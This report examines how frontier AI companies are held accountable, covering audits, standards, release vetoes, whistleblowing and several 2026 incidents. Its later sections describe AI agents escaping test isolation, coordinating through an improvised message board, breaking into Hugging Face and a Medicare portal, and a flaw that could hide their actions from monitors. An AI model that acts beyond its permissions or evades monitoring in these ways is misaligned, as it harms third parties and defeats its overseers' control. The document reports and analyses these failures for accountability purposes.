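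Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who believe the former employees will probably tell evaluators less.

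### What a technical standard certifies

A company can also point to a certificate. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, and requires a policy, defined responsibilities, a process for assessing risks, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside certifier examines records and interviews staff to check whether these are in place and working. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

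Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish that a model is safe. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one's filters failed ten times as often as the other's. In the terms used for meat plants and airliners, ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, not a performance standard. Certification still gives some assurance, especially on internal audit, which many companies' safety frameworks leave out. A certificate may cover only some of a company's products, so a buyer should check its scope.

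The European Union wants standards with more legal weight. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request and officially recognised. If a company meets it, regulators presume that the company complies with the matching part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects for the EU's AI Act, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. They missed their April 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. Those duties concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so a company could not use even the finished standards to certify a frontier model as safe.

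The European drafters are also writing their own quality management standard rather than adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands. The international standard is built around an organisation's own objectives, so a company could manage its own risks very well and still fail to protect the health, safety and rights of other people, which the AI Act is meant to protect.

Companies play a large part in writing these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, calculated in early 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Their involvement can be legitimate, since companies employ many of the people who understand the technology, and aircraft makers also help write aviation standards. But the work takes years and pays little, so a charity will struggle to send anyone, while a large company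 can send several people.

For frontier models, the EU relies for now on a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies and others, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. The safety chapter asks for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

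OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code after it appeared in July 2025, though Google warned that the EU's rules could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI had shown that a company could sign the safety chapter alone, so Meta's refusal to sign even that chapter needs a separate explanation. Meta's objection could still be sincere, and parts of the Code may well go further than the law requires.

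### How an audit differs from a test

A tester finds out what a model does under certain conditions. An auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard, using evidence that the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed proposal for such audits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit he launched in January 2026 to promote these audits.

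| | External testing today | Auditing as AVERI proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, or the evaluator from its own funds | Usually the company for now, with a search for alternatives |
| Who chooses | The company | The company, under standard terms that stop it from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| What outsiders see | Usually a model, and sometimes records and staff | The whole organisation, including security, internal use of models and how it makes decisions |
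| Who reads the report | The company, and the public if the terms allow | The board and executives in full, sometimes a regulator, and the public in summary |

Auditors have long faced a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, and it failed to expose the fraud that ruined the company. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Accenture, raises a similar concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's reviewers may be honest, but their employer could lose a valuable partner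 if they are too critical.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should have to disclose such ties and that people should wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit proves. The first matches today's best practice, in which outsiders still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more private information and examine the whole organisation, and they recommend that the companies closest to the frontier adopt it soon. An auditor working at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. They concede that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

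Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. State legislators have also turned to auditing, with an audit law in Illinois and a registry of auditors in California. A law can make a company undergo an audit it would rather avoid, while a registry only helps it find an auditor unless another rule requires it to hire one. The Decoder reports that AVERI hopes business customers and insurers will demand audits even without a legal requirement.

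OpenAI says its four assessors support its commitments under the White House Accord. But each is assigned to examine a particular part of the company's work, and none is assigned to audit its safety controls as a whole. Goodfire seems closer to a contractor than an auditor, as Mowshowitz points out, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Opponents of compulsory audits can fairly object that there is no agreement on what an AI auditor should check. OpenAI similarly told NPR that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. Without a standard, an audit could be an expensive opinion or a box-ticking exercise that a careless company could pass as easily as a careful one. Brundage and colleagues share the worry about box-ticking and accept that standards for outside assessment are still at an early stage.

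Even without an agreed definition of a safe model, an auditor can check whether a company did what it said it did. The auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests in its system card, whether it left out bad results, and whether the people who are supposed to approve a release did approve it. This works only if the company's claims are specific enough to be false, which is another reason to object to the vague wording in many safety frameworks.

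Financial auditing also began before its standards were settled. From 1933, US law required companies selling shares to the public to provide independently audited accounts, but the accounting profession did not adopt a general set of auditing standards until 1948. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets, mostly stock in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. The profession responded by telling auditors to inspect stock in person.

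## Who inside the company can stop a release

An auditor can tell a company's directors that a model is unsafe, but somebody inside the company still has to hold it back, perhaps after customers have been promised a date and the quarter's revenue depends on it. An outsider can ask five things about any company that says it could do this:

1. Who decides whether to release a model?
2. Who can overrule that decision?
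3. Who appoints and removes the people with the veto?
4. Who would lose money from a delay?
5. Has anyone used the veto?

A veto means little if the chief executive can replace the people who hold it. A formal power can also fail the first time it is used. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive, but he was reinstated within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

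Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had no duty to make money for investors, but they agreed to reinstate him within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Many people concluded from the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman that no board can defy a company's investors and staff, whatever its legal powers. Others blame how the board handled the removal. The directors gave almost no examples of Altman's lack of candour, even to senior staff, and had no plan for the reaction. They asked employees to accept on trust a decision that threatened their jobs and a planned sale of their shares.

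Altman's defenders think the company corrected a mistake. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The law firm that conducted the review for OpenAI's new board also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

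The board's poor handling probably explains much of the outcome, and stopping a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Few employees would resign because a model came out two months late. But if a chief executive ignored an order to delay, the directors' last resort would be to dismiss him, and people at OpenAI remember that three of the four directors who tried that in 2023 lost their seats.

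### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and 26% of the shares. Microsoft got 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Because the non-profit was a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan, and they insisted on conditions before letting it proceed.

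The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the most important rules on who can stop a release at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risk is within the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.

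Most release decisions never need to go that far. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. That would help, but the group's members would still be employees blocking their own boss. The committee is better placed to refuse a release because Altman cannot dismiss its chair on his own.

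The committee has used its power, which makes it the best-documented case of an unusual structure restraining a frontier company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked to delay a model and had met no pushback. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but adds that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The committee may have stopped something dangerous or just waited a few days for a missing test result.

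There are several reasons to doubt that the committee would push hard in a crisis. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards after the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The foundation also has a lot to lose from a delay, since it will fund its charitable work from its shares, which were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026.

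The attorneys general anticipated part of this problem. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware News, 2025) records a condition that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI met the condition in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

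A committee also can't act on problems it doesn't know about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when there was no release to halt. The committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have demanded changes after the earlier security failures. Not For Private Gain says the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about those failures.

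OpenAI's structure has an advantage over the other companies' because a public official can go to court over it. California's attorney general can take disputes about the agreement's conditions to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or who controls it. Under Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, this gives OpenAI a forum with real powers.

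OpenAI's restructuring supports the companies' claim that such arrangements can bind them. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan after talks with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's purpose. An ordinary company would not have had to satisfy either state, so charity law deserves at least as much credit for the changes as OpenAI's good intentions.

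The next test may be a stock-market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, and the agreement with California lets the foundation's board give them up. Anyone reading OpenAI's eventual prospectus should check whether the foundation still holds those shares and whether the committee's contract with the company is still in force.

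### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats by themselves.

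The trust's majority is weaker than it looks because one of its four directors needs extra approval. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, says this approval must come from the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says stock-exchange rules would normally require independent members, but Anthropic is using an exemption. If Head Topics is right, the trust can freely choose three directors and the founders another three. In a dispute over a release, the deciding vote could belong to a director whom neither side can choose alone.

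The trust has no general power to stop a release either. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, managers need the trust's approval only when their case for a release rests largely on the risks that competitors' models already pose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to replace him. By then, the model might have been on sale for weeks. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on a dangerous model.

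Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between its managers, the board and the trust. He thinks any company should name the person who can impose a pause and say what evidence would trigger it. Anyone who overrides a pause should also have to record the reasons before the release. These rules would take little effort for Anthropic to adopt and would give an auditor something definite to check.

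For three years, outsiders could not tell how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust, as a safeguard against the trustees. A later essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the possibility that investors could overrule the trustees, but the terms that would have settled this were secret. Anthropic filed the trust agreement publicly in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares.

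Listing made the trust easier to judge, but it also gave the founders more power, because Anthropic created their special share for the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School says the trust's authority was "watered down" before the listing.

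Investors, by contrast, have little say. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote those shares on general matters. This should make it easier for Anthropic to accept a loss for the sake of safety, if the founders want to. At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to rush a release but doesn't remove the company's need for money.

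That need is easier to estimate than anyone's motives. Sharma suggests that a finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost before approving a launch. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power, at about $70.7 billion over the 12 months from the end of September. Spread evenly, that is about $17 billion for 90 days. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares, and its existing models would still bring in revenue during the delay. Anthropic could almost certainly afford to wait, so it would struggle to excuse a rushed release in the next year by saying it had no choice.

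Anthropic's directors also have more legal freedom than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, even on safety, where OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a sizeable stake sue over how the directors strike this balance, and an outside shareholder who wants to enforce the trust's terms needs at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

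### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to ordinary listed companies, and their safety staff answer to the same executives as everyone else. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. The Future of Life Institute could not work out which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release if its executives objected.

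| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Altman or his delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Executives | Executives |
| Who can overrule them | The foundation's safety committee | The board; the trust in limited cases | Alphabet's management and board | Zuckerberg and the board |
| Who controls those people | The foundation's board | The trust and the founders | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by Google's two founders | Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes |
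| Who would lose money | The foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | Founders, investors and staff, but not the trustees | Alphabet's shareholders | Meta's shareholders, including Zuckerberg |
| Known vetoes | Two formal requests for delay | None | None | None |

Ordinary companies can still be careful about releases. Mark Zuckerberg could cancel a model at Meta, and no investor could outvote him. Managers at several companies have held models back, but a veto is needed when managers want to go ahead. Meta's shareholders had no veto when they raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The company resisted them for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

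### What employees can do

Employees often know about a problem before any director does, so a company that silences them also weakens its board. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some people. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

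Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares under the terms. It dropped them and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

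In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

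California has closed part of that gap. Since January 2026, its frontier AI law has barred developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the people who use it informed. But the protection against punishment covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. The law may not protect an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger, or someone who goes to a newspaper instead of an official.

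Federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders, a different kind of protection that now covers Anthropic's staff. It could help someone who knew that the company had lied to investors about its safeguards, but it would not help someone who simply thought a model was too dangerous.

A good whistleblowing policy is not enough if staff expect to be punished for using it. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In the best-known case, Meta persuaded an arbitrator in March 2025 to stop a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. The book was mostly about Facebook's conduct rather than AI, but an AI researcher at Meta could easily conclude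 that they would also risk legal action by criticizing the company. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, yet some former colleagues of the people it dismissed in October 2026 are reportedly afraid to speak to outside evaluators.

Staff can also act together. In July 2026, employees signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A letter cannot stop a release, but a threat to resign might. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and showed how much power they have when they agree, though they used it to overrule the board.

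## Judging conduct after something goes wrong

Vetoes, audits and whistleblower protections aim to prevent harm, but they did not always succeed in 2026, when AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed cases. A company's behaviour is often easier to judge after such an incident than before it, because the victim also has records and can contradict the company.

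A responsible company does seven things after an incident:

1. It detects the problem itself, before a victim has to.
2. It contains the problem, and does not restart the work until it understands what went wrong.
3. It tells the people affected, early enough for them to protect themselves.
4. It tells the authorities, who may know of other victims.
5. It publishes an account that includes its own mistakes.
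6. It admits outside investigators and lets them see enough to disagree with it.
7. It changes its practice in ways that somebody else can check.

Publishing a description of a flaw before it is repaired can help the next attacker, but that is no reason to delay a private warning to the victim.

### How aviation separates investigation from blame

After an accident, everyone involved has a reason to say little, because an honest admission could lose them a lawsuit or a job. Aviation reduces this problem by giving investigation and punishment to different bodies. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Airlines must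 notify it of an accident immediately. Manufacturers usually send engineers to help with the investigation, but the NTSB does not let their lawyers or insurers take part. People who sue for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use many of the facts its investigators gather.

The company can still face punishment, because the FAA and prosecutors make their own decisions about the same accident, as they did with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes.

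Pilots have a similar arrangement for smaller mistakes. They can report these mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation some other way.

By the same reasoning, an AI company deserves credit for admitting a mistake that nobody else would have found, because otherwise the next company will keep quiet. The admission doesn't excuse the mistake. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI, so the company usually decides whether to let investigators in.

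### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into it, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the cyber tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, fixed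 the weaknesses they knew about and told the software's maker. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. That is believable, but some of its staff had seen the messages weeks earlier, and the information never reached the people who needed it.

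OpenAI's quick restart on 7 July looks like its worst decision. It knew by then that its agents could take control of an internal system, and it had not worked out how they were cooperating. But the agents escaped the second time through a different flaw that nobody had known about, so OpenAI might not have found it even if it had waited longer.

Better monitoring probably would have helped. OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the attack.

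Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted an investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. It went public the next day.

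OpenAI was slow to discover the incident, but it admitted its role quickly once it had. It might not have been able to stay silent for long, since Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. But outsiders would have struggled to discover the warnings in May and June, and OpenAI published those in August even though they made it look careless. It also revised its public account as it learned more, adding, for example, that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections aren't a sign of failure as long as the company dates them and makes them openly.

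### How Australia found out about the Medicare breach

The Australian case is less flattering to OpenAI. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

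OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Counting 12 days in June, 31 in July, 31 in August and 10 in September gives an interval of 84 days. (The first date is American and the second Australian. On either country's calendar alone, it is 83.)

How much of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach, and how much came after, matters more than the total. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that, according to documents tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI apparently didn't know about it for about 55 days, until it searched back through billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the agency.

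OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. But it sent a five-paragraph email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, though it also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The email also seems to have been wrong on an important point. It stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and officials repeated this reassurance in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. By 29 September, OpenAI was saying the model had accessed credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). If four weeks of checking did not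 settle the facts, Services Australia would have been better off with an incomplete warning in August and a correction later.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also reports that Altman had declined to appear. Marles met Altman in September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying a Guardian report. Altman may not have known about the breach at the time.

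The Australian government was also slow. Its staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. A phone call from OpenAI to the right person might have saved several days. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime minister's office heard the next day. So OpenAI is not solely to blame for the two weeks between its email and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of the breach on 24 September. Albanese said the company had given notice far too late and in an unacceptable way. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, after the apology, he said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

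In mid-September OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing such incidents. According to an Australian official's email, which cited news reports, the deadlines are six business days for an incident that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had run from 12 August, the public would have learned about the Medicare breach by 28 August.

### Who knew what, and when

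The table shows the main dates in 2026. A blank means that the date is unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI, that its models were responsible |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from Albanese |
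| OpenAI and US government websites | Summer | | | 25 September, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | | | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth case | | | | September, from Anthropic |

Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's first three cases happened during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. One of its models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the cases itself, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest breach happened by the end of April, so the public learned of it at least 91 days later, compared with 98 days for the Medicare portal. How much of that delay counts against Anthropic depends on when it found out and how soon it warned the three organisations.

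The American cases were milder. In one, OpenAI's agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI disclosed these incidents and warned the agencies. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports a more serious allegation from the evaluator Transluce, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

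The companies disclosed a lot voluntarily. OpenAI revealed the early warnings at Hugging Face and the American cases, and Anthropic revealed its own breaches. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack it suffered, and a head of government announced the Medicare breach. The emails about Medicare became public in November because an Australian senator asked for them.

By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Given the number of organisations informed, OpenAI seems to be looking seriously, but its agents also appear to have been overstepping their limits for months before anyone there noticed how often.

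### What the outside investigators could examine

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate it. Neither group took payment from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Few companies in any industry would invite critics in so soon after an embarrassing failure.

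The investigation was narrow, though. Redwood Research's edition of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes under the same title that OpenAI defined the incident as the shorter period of 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the sightings in May and everything OpenAI did after it discovered the attack. The report also covers the agents' behaviour rather than the company's management. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why nobody raised the alarm in May and why managers restarted the tests on 7 July.

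METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder lists what investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. Investigators would also need to search the training data to see how often similar things had happened. METR has an interest in the proposal because it might well do this work, but an air accident investigator would regard most of the list as routine. METR also suggests that narrower first investigations could give the public the basic facts sooner.

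### Whether the pauses were precaution or repair

Companies cite their pauses as evidence that they will make sacrifices for safety. A pause is more convincing if it came before anyone was hurt. Pausing afterwards to fix what failed is still worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence because most companies would stop for a while after their product had attacked someone.

OpenAI paused some of its work over the summer, mostly to make repairs. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune (2026) reported.

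OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for slowing down. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. Slowing down for this reason was a precaution, since OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI says the pause was expensive. It now monitors far more of its internal work, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

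Anthropic also stopped some work, announcing on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had already broken into other organisations, so these steps were also corrective.

OpenAI paused training for the second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That dates the start of the pause to 20 September, five days before OpenAI disclosed the incidents on US government websites. Condon reported instead that OpenAI decided to pause hours after those disclosures,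 which would make the pause look like a response to bad publicity.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found and cut off internet access before restarting training. It announced the restart 22 days later, on 23 October.

OpenAI also decided for itself that it had met its condition. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

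Even so, the September pause is good evidence that OpenAI's practice had changed. In early July its agents had taken over an internal service, and testing stopped for about two days. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a lesser escape, which it said it had contained. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are also expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the on-call team had let the test continue. An auditor could use the alert records to check whether staff follow this rule.

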